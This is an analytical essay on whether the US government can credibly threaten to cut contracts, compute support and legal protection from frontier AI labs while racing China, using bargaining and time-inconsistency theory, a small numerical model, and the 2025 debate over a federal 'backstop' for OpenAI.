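# Can the US Government Credibly Threaten to Withdraw Support from Leading AI Labs While It Competes with China?

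## What state support could a frontier AI lab lose?

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The main American ones are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet; and xAI, founded by Elon Musk and now part of his rocket company, SpaceX. These labs rely mostly on customers and investors, but each also gets support from the government. Federal agencies buy their models, officials can speed up or delay the data centers they depend on, and Washington can protect them from state laws, lawsuits and foreign spies.

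State support is anything a government gives a lab and could take away. It includes contracts, protection and help with compute, meaning the chips, data centers, power and land a lab needs to train and run its models. The power to withdraw this support appeals to people worried about the dangers of advanced AI because a government could use it to penalize a lab that behaves unsafely, without creating a new regulator. The size of the penalty depends on how much the lab needs the support.

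### Contracts

The best-known federal deals with the labs date from the summer of 2025, when the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI to build prototype military tools. Each agreement is worth up to $200 million, but the labs would receive the combined $800 million only if the office exercised every option in all four (Breaking Defense, 2025).

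The Pentagon legally committed $1,999,998 to OpenAI at signing, about one percent of the agreement's headline value. The total was still $2.0 million in March 2026, according to HigherGov, a database of federal contracts. By then officials had extended the agreement by a year and raised its potential value by $1. Anthropic's agreement started with the same commitment, according to HigherGov's copy of the announcement. Other deals have also been small, at least on the public record. US Cyber Command gave OpenAI $3.5 million for training on an AI platform, and the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole federal government, announced that Anthropic would offer Claude to all three branches for $1 (GSA 2025).

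Anthropic has put a much higher value on its government business. In March 2026, after the Trump administration had ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, the company's head of public sector told a court that it expected to immediately lose more than $150 million a year from existing and anticipated Defense Department contracts. He expected public-sector revenue in 2026 to run at more than half a billion dollars a year, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. Both figures are probably near the top of the plausible range, because they include contracts that Anthropic had not yet signed and the company was trying to persuade a judge that it faced irreparable harm.

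Even so, they are small next to the company's revenue. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing for its stock-market listing, gives revenue of $16,956 million for the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. That is about $184 million a day. The table shows how long Anthropic would take to bring in each of the main sums at that rate.

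| Sum | Amount | Equivalent in Anthropic's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon money committed to OpenAI's 2025 agreement by March 2026 | $2.0 million | 16 minutes |
| Ceiling of one lab's agreement | $200 million | 26 hours |
| Ceilings of all four agreements | $800 million | 4 days |
| Anthropic's expected public-sector revenue, per year | over $500 million | about 3 days |
| Anthropic's short-term compute, third quarter of 2026 | $5.0 billion | 27 days |
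| Anthropic's commitments to Google's cloud | $121.3 billion | 1.8 years |
| All of Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments | $895.4 billion | 13 years |

Money from federal contracts also matters less each quarter. When Anthropic's executives went to court, half a billion dollars a year was roughly 2.6 percent of the company's sales at their first-quarter rate. By the third quarter it was under one percent. Revenue more than tripled between those quarters, during an open fight with the administration. A lab can evidently grow without the government's goodwill. But the courts were still deciding how much of the ban could stand, so the effect of a complete, uncontested cut-off is still unknown.

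A lab that loses its Pentagon contract loses the chance to advise the Pentagon and learn from it, as well as the money. According to documents obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit and reported in The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), the labs brief the Pentagon on where AI is heading and comment on its plans for adopting the technology. In return, they may receive briefings on military missions and threats.

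A lab may also lose other customers. Anthropic's executives said that more than 100 businesses had contacted the company in alarm, that talks worth about $180 million with financial institutions had run into trouble, and that one financial technology firm had halved a $10 million contract. The chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, estimated that the government's actions could cut 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars." Nearly all of that loss, which is many times larger than the canceled contracts, would have come from companies being scared off, and officials cannot easily control its size.

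### Compute

The labs spend their money mainly on compute. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895.4 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company held $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. It has to cover the difference from future sales and investors. No federal program supports a single lab on anything like this scale, and Anthropic buys its capacity from commercial suppliers.

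The government mainly gives labs permission to build and helps them build faster. In a July 2025 executive order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, President Trump told agencies to shorten reviews for data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, make federal land available, and arrange loans, grants and tax incentives for qualifying projects. The Defense Production Act of 1950 also lets a president move chosen orders to the front of a supplier's queue. Public computing programs matter less because the best-known one, the National AI Research Resource pilot, mainly serves academic researchers.

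A lab that lost a federal site or a loan guarantee would look for another site or lender. It would pay more and wait longer, and waiting is expensive. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments, which it said cost significantly more than capacity secured years ahead. That spending and $2.0 billion in charges for a donation program were the main reasons it went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Slower permits would make a lab rely more on short-term compute, which would hurt its margins but not threaten its existence.

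The government could do far more damage by going after a lab's suppliers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's products and barred all defense contractors from doing any business with the company, "even if unrelated to the military." Those contractors include large chip and cloud companies. In March, Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) noted that Hegseth's words, taken literally, would have forced a supplier of chips vital to Anthropic's survival to drop it, but cautioned that the formal notice might be much narrower. An order that broad, if it held, would be close to fatal for the company, while losing the $200 million agreement would not.

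### Protection

Protection is the hardest of the three to value, because most of its benefit is harm that a lab avoids. It covers rescue from financial failure and shelter from liability, state laws, foreign theft and hostile federal regulation.

The labs have been most open about wanting protection from state law. In March 2025 filings, OpenAI complained that state rules could impose burdensome compliance requirements, and Google asked for federal pre-emption, meaning a national law that overrides state laws on frontier models. Two months later, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, which never became law. The law article *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) discusses both episodes and examines how governments and companies use competition with China to argue against regulation. OpenAI and Anthropic also both proposed that the government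 share classified intelligence about threats to help guard against foreign theft.

Hostile regulation can affect a lab's whole business, not just the small part that serves the government. In June 2026, during a standoff between the administration and Anthropic over the company's models, a commentator quoted by Fortune (2026) speculated that OpenAI might now hesitate to release its next model, for fear of losing billions in revenue to "the same kind of order." A loss of that size is plausible, because a few weeks without its main product would cost a company taking in $17 billion a quarter more than the four Pentagon contract ceilings combined.

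Much of this protection is awkward to withdraw from only one lab. A federal law that overrides state rules covers every developer, so repealing it to punish one company would punish the rest too. The government can withhold threat intelligence from a single lab, but if Chinese spies then stole that lab's models, the United States would share the loss. An order against a particular company's products has neither problem, so it is the measure officials could most easily use as a targeted threat.

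Losing federal support would also affect each lab differently. Alphabet could cover the loss of Google DeepMind's federal work with its advertising revenue. xAI is part of a company that launches rockets for NASA and the Pentagon, which gives Washington more leverage over it than its AI contract alone would.

### Moral hazard

Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk when someone else is expected to bear part of the loss. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion and lowers the chance of a $100 billion disaster by two percentage points. It saves $2 billion in expected losses, so a lab that would bear the whole loss has good reason to pay for it. If the lab expects others to bear three-quarters of the loss, its own expected saving drops to $500 million, less than the measure costs. Support that survives a disaster has a similar effect, because a lab that expects to keep its contracts,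 suppliers and legal protection has less to lose from causing one. Some moral hazard is unavoidable. Anthropic warned investors that no single insurer, and possibly not the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Victims or taxpayers would bear whatever insurers and the lab could not pay. This does not prove that any lab has skimped on safety. Customers, employees and the founders' own convictions also give labs reasons to be careful, and a believable threat to withdraw support would add another.

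### The race with China

For two years, officials have given reasons not to carry out such a threat. Within days of taking office in January 2025, Trump replaced Joe Biden's AI policy with an order to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance." In Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a May hearing called "Winning the AI Race," argued that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations." The White House titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race*. Democrats have been friendlier to safeguards, but Biden also insisted in his farewell address that America, not China, must lead the world in AI.

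The purchasing announcements use the same language. When CDAO awarded its agreements in July 2025, its chief, Doug Matty, cited the need to "maintain strategic advantage over our adversaries." GSA promoted its one-dollar deal for Claude as a way to cement American leadership. So the agencies that would have to cancel a contract had already publicly justified it as a contribution to the race.

The labs have also come to argue in terms of national security and competition with China, most clearly in their March 2025 submissions to the White House. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", argued that state regulation could undermine national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Google also cited national security in its request for federal pre-emption of state laws. Anthropic, which has built its reputation on caution,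 asked the government to remove barriers to rapid AI deployment. It also said that without enough energy, American developers might have to move overseas, where authoritarian governments were already courting them. With that warning, Anthropic came close to threatening the government with the labs' own withdrawal.

The belief behind all this, which Abiri calls the "Regulation Sacrifice," is that each extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. Abiri identifies three assumptions beneath it and rejects them all: that a lead lasts, that rules seriously slow developers down, and that racing without safeguards leaves a country safer on balance. Against the first, Abiri cites a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. If a lead shrinks that quickly, extending it isn't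 worth giving up safety.

The two percent figure is a good reason to doubt that any lead will be permanent, but it is less reassuring as a guide to what officials will do. Someone who believes the race is close can read it as proof that even a month's delay is too long, which makes the case for acting against a leading lab look weaker still. Cutting off one company also differs from regulating an industry. A rule slows every lab a little, while a cut-off takes one lab's models away from the government, and perhaps from everyone, and the damage depends on how well competitors can fill the gap. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the Pentagon had arranged for seven other companies to supply its classified networks, which suggests that officials do not regard every lab as irreplaceable.

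If a lab is well ahead of its competitors, penalties large enough to hurt it would also set back the US effort to compete with China. The more officials value the lead over China, the more they would lose by punishing the lab that holds it.

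## When is a threat to withdraw support believable?

A government can easily announce that any lab that behaves unsafely will lose its support. If the labs believe the announcement and take more care, officials never have to act on it. But if a lab is careless anyway, officials must either cut off a company they have called vital to beating China or let the matter drop. A lab that can guess they will let it drop has little to fear. A threat is credible if the party making it would still want to carry it out when the time came, or could not avoid doing so. Economists worked out what this requires in earlier work on foreign aid, flood defenses and state-owned factories.

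### Threats that hurt both sides

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) distinguished two kinds of threat. In the first, someone threatens to do what they would do anyway, such as fight back if attacked. In the second, they threaten to do something that would hurt both sides and that they would rather not do, such as ram another car if its driver won't give way, or call a costly strike over a few cents an hour. Threatening a collision may still be wise, because the other driver might yield. But if the other driver doesn't yield, carrying out the threat would serve no purpose and would wreck both cars.

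Schelling's remedy was to give up some freedom of choice where the other side could see it. He imagined a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. The seller has no reason to believe this buyer would walk away over another thousand dollars. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. With the forfeit, any higher price would cost him over $21,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. A seller who knows about the bet has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

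Schelling also noticed a weak point in this tactic. The seller could offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. For a government, the third party is often its own legislature. When a law fixes the position of US negotiators and Congress will not meet again in time to change it, foreign governments can see that the negotiators cannot concede. A waiver, which is a legal power to set the rule aside, would make the law less binding because the other side would know whom to lobby.

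Foreign aid resembles state support for a lab, since the donor usually wants the recipient to succeed. Schelling argued that ending aid altogether could hurt both governments so much that the recipient would not believe the threat, though it might believe a threat to make a small cut for each small misuse of funds. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he later recalled seeing the idea of binding oneself at work during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations, starting with the Marshall Plan.

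He also described an aid threat that failed because it had no baseline. In 1950 the Economic Cooperation Administration, which ran the Marshall Plan, declared that it would give more aid to countries with especially sound policies and less to others. But it had not settled how much each country would otherwise receive, so nobody could have told afterwards whether it had rewarded or penalized anyone. A vague warning that a careless lab will do worse in the next round of contracts or permits has the same problem.

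Schelling wanted threats to leave as little room for judgment as possible. If a government promises to punish a "serious safety failure" without defining one, then after an accident both the lab and the officials will want to conclude that the failure was not serious. The officials would find it harder to ignore a missed deadline for reporting an incident. A late report may matter much less than the accident itself, but Schelling accepted this kind of tradeoff. He suggested, for example, penalizing people for carrying weapons rather than for using them, because others can see the weapon.

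A government can also stake its reputation on a threat. Schelling pointed out that an insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private motorist can, because the company needs drivers in future accidents to believe its threats. Washington deals with several labs and expects to deal with them for years, so it has a similar reason to follow through. However, its reputation is at stake only if outsiders can see both the threat and what came of it, which they can't if officials make the threat and drop it in private.

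### Plans that officials abandon

Schelling wrote about bargaining between opponents. In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the economists Kydland and Prescott showed that a government can have the same problem with its own citizens, even when everyone agrees on the goal. Suppose society would be better off if nobody built houses on a flood plain, so the government announces that it will not build dams and levees there. If people believed this, they would live elsewhere. But they know that once enough houses stand there, protecting them will be worth the money, so they build, and the Army Corps of Engineers then builds the dams and levees.

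A little algebra shows where the plan breaks down. Call the citizens' early decision x₁, the government's later policy π₂, and society's welfare W. A government choosing π₂ in advance would count its direct effect on welfare and also an indirect effect, which in simplified form is

(change in x₁ caused by π₂) × (change in W caused by x₁).

The indirect effect is the benefit of discouraging people from building. By the time the government has to choose, the houses are there and x₁, people's early decision, can no longer change. The indirect effect then drops out of the calculation, and a different policy looks best. The government's best policy is the same before and after people build only if they ignore what they expect it to do, or if their early decision doesn't affect welfare.

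For a frontier lab, x₁ is the care it takes while building a model and π₂ is the government's decision on whether to withdraw support. Before an accident, the main benefit of a firm policy is the extra care it produces. After an accident, no penalty can undo the lab's carelessness, so officials will look at what they can still affect, such as the risk from the lab's next model and the country's position against China. If they then keep supporting the lab, they may be making the best choice available at that point.

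The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), published when the two won the Nobel prize in economics, stresses that the problem does not depend on selfish politicians or unexpected events. Kydland and Prescott wrote that policymakers should have less discretion, but not because they are "stupid or evil." Electing better officials would therefore not be enough to make a threat against a lab believable.

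Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules, so that everyone can see when a policymaker breaks one, and procedures that make the rules slow to change. For example, they suggested that Congress legislate rules for monetary and fiscal policy that took effect only after two years. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, many countries' central bank reforms from the early 1990s onward had their roots in this research.

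Governments keep some promises that they would gain from breaking. Once an inventor has produced a new drug, society could get it more cheaply by canceling the patent, yet few people would propose that as a general policy. Patents cover a steady stream of inventions, so a country that canceled one would soon worry about getting the next invention. But there are only a handful of frontier labs, and officials who think the race with China will end in a few years may not care much about setting a good precedent.

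Kydland and Prescott also allowed for changing the rules quickly in emergencies. That exception is modest in monetary policy. With AI, an accident bad enough to call for cutting off a leading lab would probably count as an emergency, and officials could call the loss of the lab another. An emergency exception could therefore easily cover the cases Congress wrote the rule for.

### Expecting help

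János Kornai (1986), in *The Soft Budget Constraint*, examined the problem from the company's side. A firm has a soft budget constraint when it can spend more than it earns because someone else, typically the state, will cover the difference through help such as subsidies, tax exemptions or easy credit. Kornai argued that the constraint becomes softer as the firm comes to think help is more likely, and that such firms respond less to prices and become less efficient.

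Kornai's definition depends on what the firm believes, and it allows for degrees. A lab has less reason to pay for safety if it thinks there is a good chance the government would forgive it, even if it isn't certain.

Cristian Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, applies a similar idea to frontier AI. He uses the term "charity hazard" for the moral hazard that results when people expect a government to bail out an important industry or help disaster victims, and the government doesn't charge for this implicit insurance. He thinks at least two conditions must hold for it to affect AI labs:

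- The possible disasters must be large enough to trigger an emergency response from the government.
- People must see the industry as so important to the economy or national security that the government would be willing, or would have no choice but, to prop it up after such a shock.

Trout thinks the size of the possible disasters is sufficient until experts can rule out more of the dangers they warn about, such as AI agents disabling critical infrastructure. He finds it increasingly likely that the industry will be considered too important to lose, because administrations of both parties have come to treat it that way.

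A rescue, as Trout uses the term, can mean paying a bankrupt company's debts, but it also includes emergency services that contain the damage, relief for victims, and favorable loans or contracts to help the industry recover. So a government that had threatened to cancel a lab's contracts if a disaster occurred might then be under pressure to give the lab more.

There is little evidence that governments behave this way toward companies that cause disasters. Trout took what he calls a cursory look at the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill and found that such charity was quite limited, although the responsible companies relied on the government's emergency services and funds. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and argues for making labs buy insurance, so he has a professional interest in the problem, but he acknowledges this weakness in the evidence. Officials would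 probably find it easier to let an oil company suffer than a lab they believed was keeping the country ahead of China.

Trout also points out that a disaster might lead to a regulatory backlash instead of a rescue. He compares this to the backlash after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and argues that anyone who expects the same for AI must think charity hazard less likely. He adds that backlash and rescue exclude each other only "to an extent." A government could pass strict new rules for every lab and still lend the lab that caused the disaster enough money to survive.

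Fear of a backlash is also a poor substitute for a threat against a particular lab. Trout notes that one careless developer could ruin the whole industry's reputation, so much of the harm would fall on its competitors, even those that had spent heavily on safety. The threat of losing its own support would give a lab a more direct reason to be careful, provided it believed the threat.

### A small model

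The following illustrative model combines these ideas. It does not come from any of the works above, and its numbers are invented and in arbitrary units.

The lab moves first and decides whether to take care. If it doesn't, there is some chance that an investigator proves it, and the government then decides whether to withdraw support. Care costs the lab c = 2, losing support would cost it S = 10, and the probability of proof is d = 0.5. The chance that the government withdraws support once it has the proof is p. A careless lab therefore expects to lose p × d × S, and it takes care if

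p × d × S ≥ c.

With these numbers, the left side is 5p, so p must be at least 0.4. If the lab thinks the government is less likely than that to follow through, it will skip precautions to avoid their cost.

The government compares what it would gain and lose by withdrawing. It gains B = 4 from the further harm it averts and R = 3 in reputation with other labs. Harm that the lab has already done does not count toward B, for the same reason that Kydland and Prescott's houses no longer affect the decision about levees. The withdrawal cost, K, is what officials think the country would lose. It depends on L, the value they put on the lab's part in the national lead, and on s, the share of the lab's work that substitutes could take over soon enough to matter:

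K = (1 − s) × L.

Officials withdraw support if B + R is at least K. Suppose that L = 20 and that substitutes could replace 20 percent of the lab's work (s = 0.2). Then K is 16, more than the 7 that officials would gain, so they would keep supporting the lab. The lab can work this out, so the threat is not believable. If substitutes could replace 70 percent of its work, K would be only 6 and officials would withdraw support. The lab would then expect to lose 5 by being careless and only 2 by being careful, so it would be careful. The threat becomes believable at s = 0.65, where K is exactly 7.

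If the threat works, the government never has to carry it out. It keeps buying from the original lab, and the threat is believable because it could switch to the substitutes. A long period without withdrawals could therefore mean either that labs take the threat seriously or that officials would never act on it. Telling which is true requires looking at what happened after a lab was demonstrably careless.

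The model also assumes that the lab knows L. In reality the lab has to guess, and its uncertainty can help the government. If s is 0.2 and the lab thinks every value of L from 0 to 20 is equally likely, officials would withdraw support if L were 8.75 or less, so the lab puts the chance of withdrawal at about 44 percent. That is just enough to make care worthwhile, even if officials privately put L at 20 and are bluffing. Central banks rely on similar vagueness about which banks they would rescue. But US officials have spent two years publicly stressing the importance of the lead over China, and a lab that believes them and concludes that L is at least 10 can rule out a withdrawal.

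### What would change the result

The table starts from the case in which the threat is empty, with s = 0.2, and changes one thing at a time.

| Change | From | To | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| More substitutes (s) | 0.2 | 0.65 | K falls to 7 and officials would withdraw support |
| A less valued lead (L) | 20 | 8.75 | K falls to 7 and officials would withdraw support |
| A higher override cost (A) | 0 | 9 | Backing down becomes as costly as withdrawing support |
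| A smaller penalty | K = 16 | K = 7 | Works only if the lab still loses at least 4 |
| Better proof (d) | 0.5 | 1 | The lab takes care once p reaches 0.2, but K stays at 16 |

The override cost, A, is the political, legal or procedural burden officials face if they don't carry out a withdrawal that a rule calls for. It works like the $5,000 bet in Schelling's story. Officials now withdraw support if B + R + A is at least K. B and R add up to 7, so A must be at least 9 to reach K. A law could create such a cost by, for instance, requiring the president to defend each exception before Congress.

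Better proof of carelessness does not deter a lab that knows officials would ignore it, but it becomes valuable once there is a reasonable chance that they would act. Proof can also be too weak for any threat to work. If the chance of catching a careless lab were below 20 percent, the lab would lose less, on average, from a cut-off than from being careful, even if officials always withdrew support when they caught it.

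Smaller changes can work in combination. If substitutes could replace 40 percent of the lab's work and officials valued its contribution to the lead at 15, K would be 9, and an override cost of 2 would close the gap. This combination is more realistic than tripling the supply of substitutes or persuading officials to stop caring about competition with China.

Adding substitutes may also make the labs harder to deter. In a race, a careful lab loses ground while it tests its models, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports an objection from inside the industry that a lab that slows down may lose its commercial leadership to a rival. With the numbers above, a careless lab can expect to lose at most 5, so if competition raised the total loss from being careful above 5, no threat to withdraw support would be enough. The same paper finds that, in its calibrated cases,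 total risk rises as labs are added if each lab's frontier carries a fixed hazard. It would therefore be safer to prepare existing competitors to take over a lab's government work than to fund new entrants.

A lab that expects a rescue is also harder to deter. Suppose a lab found to be careless but not cut off would receive emergency help worth 4. Carelessness could then bring a reward as well as a penalty, and p would have to reach about 0.57 before the lab took care.

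Officials would also withdraw support, even with few substitutes, if they came to believe that doing so would avert harm worth 13 instead of 4. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a formal model to make a similar argument about countries. It finds that a moratorium on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) can serve a state's own interest once the expected cost of losing control exceeds the expected benefit of geopolitical supremacy. The same comparison should apply to a single lab, but officials would have to be convinced of the danger before the disaster, when the evidence is weakest.

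### What the model leaves out

The model treats the government as a single decision-maker, but the officials who buy from a lab, investigate it and worry about China may work in different agencies and disagree. If two officials must both approve a withdrawal and each has an independent 60 percent chance of agreeing, the overall chance is 36 percent, which is too low to make the lab take care. If one official whose approval is required firmly supports the lab, it may keep government support even when all the others want to withdraw it.

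Officials also have careers to protect. Sergei Guriev, in *Soft budget constraints and state capitalism*, argues that bureaucrats who supervise failing state-owned companies prefer to keep them afloat and gamble on a recovery, because letting them fail would mean admitting their own failure. The frontier labs are private companies, but an official who picked one for a major contract and praised it in public might be similarly reluctant to withdraw support, even without any threat from China.

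L is officials' estimate, which can be wrong. For instance, they may overrate how long a lead will last, as Abiri argues. If the lab's real contribution to the country's position were worth 8 and s were 0.2, the loss from withdrawing support would be 6.4, and withdrawing would be the right decision. But officials who valued the contribution at 20 would refuse to withdraw support. The labs have an incentive to encourage a high estimate because it protects them.

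Anger can make a threat believable even when carrying it out would hurt whoever made it. Schelling observed that someone might convince an opponent by pretending to want revenge badly enough to accept that damage, and that this is easiest for people who really are vengeful. An administration known for holding grudges may therefore have some advantage in making threats, but its anger may have nothing to do with safety. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) warns that a powerful regulator could retaliate against labs that fall out of political favor.

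Withdrawing support for political reasons would weaken the reward for being careful. Suppose that every lab has a one-in-five chance of losing its support this way, however it behaves. A careful lab then has less to protect, and p must rise from 0.4 to 0.5 to make care worthwhile. If the government punished careful labs as often as careless ones, the threat would not improve safety, even if everyone believed it.

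Finally, a lab may believe a threat and still refuse. Its founders may value a principle more than the government's business, or they may have publicly committed themselves before the government made the threat. Schelling thought that real obstinacy was among the best defenses against a threat, as long as the other side learned of it in time. Otherwise, both sides lose. If the government had bound itself to carry out its threat in the case with few substitutes, it would give up 16 to gain 7, and the lab would lose 10. Both would then want a way out, but each would want the other to look as if it had backed down.

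## Is the promise of no bailout believable?

A lab that expects the government to save it from bankruptcy is harder to deter, and its lenders have less reason to check whether it is being careful. The Trump administration ruled out such a rescue in November 2025, a day after OpenAI's finance chief appeared to ask for one.

### The backstop episode

On November 5, 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told the Wall Street Journal that the company hoped to pay for its chips with help from banks, private equity and perhaps the government, which could provide "the backstop, the guarantee that allows the financing to happen." When the interviewer asked if she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, she answered "Exactly." She called AI almost a national strategic asset and mentioned competition with China, but said she had nothing to announce (transcript in Chat GPT Is Eating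 the World, *OpenAI Sarah Friar sparks firestorm in suggesting federal government "backstop"*, 2025).

Friar said that with a guarantee, lenders would charge less interest, because the government would repay them if OpenAI couldn't, and would lend a larger share of the price of chips. On a $10 billion chip order, OpenAI would have to find $5 billion elsewhere if lenders covered half, but only $2 billion if a guarantee persuaded them to cover 80 percent. Taxpayers would then carry much of the risk.

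She retracted the remark that night. She wrote that OpenAI was "not seeking a government backstop" and that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point," according to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*. The next day David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and crypto, posted that there would be no federal bailout for AI. He wrote that the country had at least five major frontier companies and that "if one fails, others will take its place." WMBD Radio reported that he also wanted to make permitting and power generation easier.

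OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted his own denial the same day. He wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers, and that it should fail if it made mistakes it couldn't fix. But he still saw several roles for the government in the post, which CIOL (2025) quoted at length. The government could guarantee loans for American chip factories, an idea OpenAI had discussed with officials, and could build and own computing power itself. According to CIOL, he also accepted the state as insurer of last resort against catastrophes such as an AI-driven cyberattack on a whole nation. Altman's denial therefore covered a lab that loses in the market, but left open what the government should do after a disaster, when a threat to withdraw support would matter most.

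OpenAI had already made written requests for substantial government help. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, listed them in a letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). In March 2025 the company had suggested tax credits and loans. In October it had asked the administration to extend a tax credit for chip manufacturing to AI data centers, and to use the Defense Production Act for loan guarantees or grants. Warren asked Sacks and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, whether anyone had drawn up plans for an "explicit or implicit backstop." The White House had not replied by late January, according to *Warren Presses OpenAI CEO on Spending Commitments and Bailout Requests* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026).

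The promise of no bailout therefore rests mainly on a post from the personal account of Sacks, an adviser who had left his White House job by June 2026. A few weeks after ruling out a bailout, he also wrote that AI-related investment accounted for half of economic growth and that "a reversal would risk recession," according to the Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*. He was not offering money, but an official who believes this would find it hard to let several labs fail.

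### One failure or several

Sacks's argument depends on other labs being able to replace one that fails. He made an earlier version of it in August 2025, when he described five American companies "vigorously competing" at the frontier and called the situation "Goldilocks." Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) notes that he also warned this could change.

The promise is believable if only one lab fails, because its customers could switch to a competitor, which could also hire its engineers and take over its data centers. Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won’t need a government bailout*, similarly argues that Silicon Valley companies fail all the time and nobody treats them like banks.

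The argument is much weaker if the labs fail together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five labs each have a 10 percent chance of failing over the next few years. If the failures are independent, then when one lab fails, 3.6 of the other four will survive on average. Now suppose instead that there is a 10 percent chance of a market crash, and that each lab has an 80 percent chance of failing if the crash happens and a 2 percent chance if it doesn't. Each lab's overall risk is still about 10 percent, but when one fails, there has probably been a crash, and on average only 1.4 of the others will survive.

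The labs' finances look closer to the second case. Warren's office described OpenAI's commitments of nearly $1.4 trillion over eight years as a web of "often circular" partnerships with Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, some of which also supply or invest in other labs. If OpenAI stopped paying, these companies would have less money for everyone else. Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against corporate concentration, calculates that the eight most valuable American technology companies made up 36 percent of the S&P 500 in March 2026. The top eight made up 15 percent at the peak of the dot-com bubble. Six of today's eight develop large language models or supply companies that do.

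Google DeepMind would probably survive even a severe crash because it has Alphabet's backing. That would save the technology but leave the government dependent on one supplier. Officials would then have almost no way to punish that lab without losing their only supplier.

Matthew Scherer, who wrote the Open Markets report, doubts that a crash in AI would require a rescue. He argues that the collapse of tech companies would not spread through the economy as bank failures do. When a bank fails, depositors at other banks may rush to withdraw their money, whereas a failed lab's customers mainly lose a service. He also denies that the AI industry is strategically important. Officials who see AI as a race with China disagree, and they would decide whether to rescue a lab.

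The government would have options between a full bailout and none. It could keep a failed lab's models running while its shareholders lost everything and its managers lost their jobs. The people who had taken the risks would still bear the consequences, so this kind of rescue would encourage carelessness much less than one that saved the company's owners.

### The value of seeming too big to fail

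A lab can benefit from the prospect of a rescue even if one never comes. In *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, an essay written a few weeks after Friar's remarks, Leicht doubts that OpenAI's main aim was a bailout, since a company that needed one might never regain investors' trust. He thinks OpenAI gained more from seeming too important to lose.

One benefit is political. Leicht observes that Trump has often been quick to drop partners who become a burden, and that a lab can protect itself by growing large enough to "raise the cost of ending government support." In the model above, the lab is trying to increase K, the withdrawal cost, which it can do by being useful against China, tying itself to the stock market, and signing deals with companies and foreign governments that would suffer if it failed.

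The other benefit is cheaper borrowing. Suppose a lab has borrowed $100 billion, has a 5 percent chance of defaulting in any year, and would repay 40 cents on the dollar if it did. Its lenders need about $3 billion a year in interest to cover their expected losses. If they come to think there is an even chance that the government would repay them in full, even though no official has promised to, they need only $1.5 billion, and the lab saves $1.5 billion a year.

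This only works while nobody looks at the idea too closely. Leicht argues that Friar spoiled it by speaking openly, because she alarmed critics and pushed the White House into a public denial. He also gives three reasons to doubt that a rescue would happen:

- Governments rescue companies for their jobs or their strategic value. The carmakers rescued in 2008 and 2009 employed many people in politically important states, whereas OpenAI employs few, mostly in California. Lockheed, rescued in 1971, was vital to the military. But if an AI bubble burst because the technology had disappointed, its strategic value would look doubtful too.
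- Much of the money in AI is easy to redirect. Many of the data centers exist only as plans, and other companies could use the finished ones, along with the chips and the staff.
- AI companies are unpopular, and so are bailouts. Politicians in both parties could build a campaign on opposing one.

Leicht's point about strategic value applies to a commercial collapse, but not to a safety disaster. A lab whose model had disabled a power grid could be bankrupted by the claims against it, but the disaster would also have shown that its technology was powerful. Officials might then be even more eager to keep that technology under American control.

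The jobs argument has also weakened as the labs turn to public investors. Open Markets estimates that roughly 60 percent of Americans own stock, so a lab with a few thousand employees could have millions of voters among its direct and indirect shareholders.

Leicht's point about reusable assets seems the most solid, although he wishes someone would study what the data centers would be used for after a crash. Unpopularity is a less reliable obstacle to a bailout. The 2008 bank rescues were unpopular too, but officials went ahead because they feared the alternative more.

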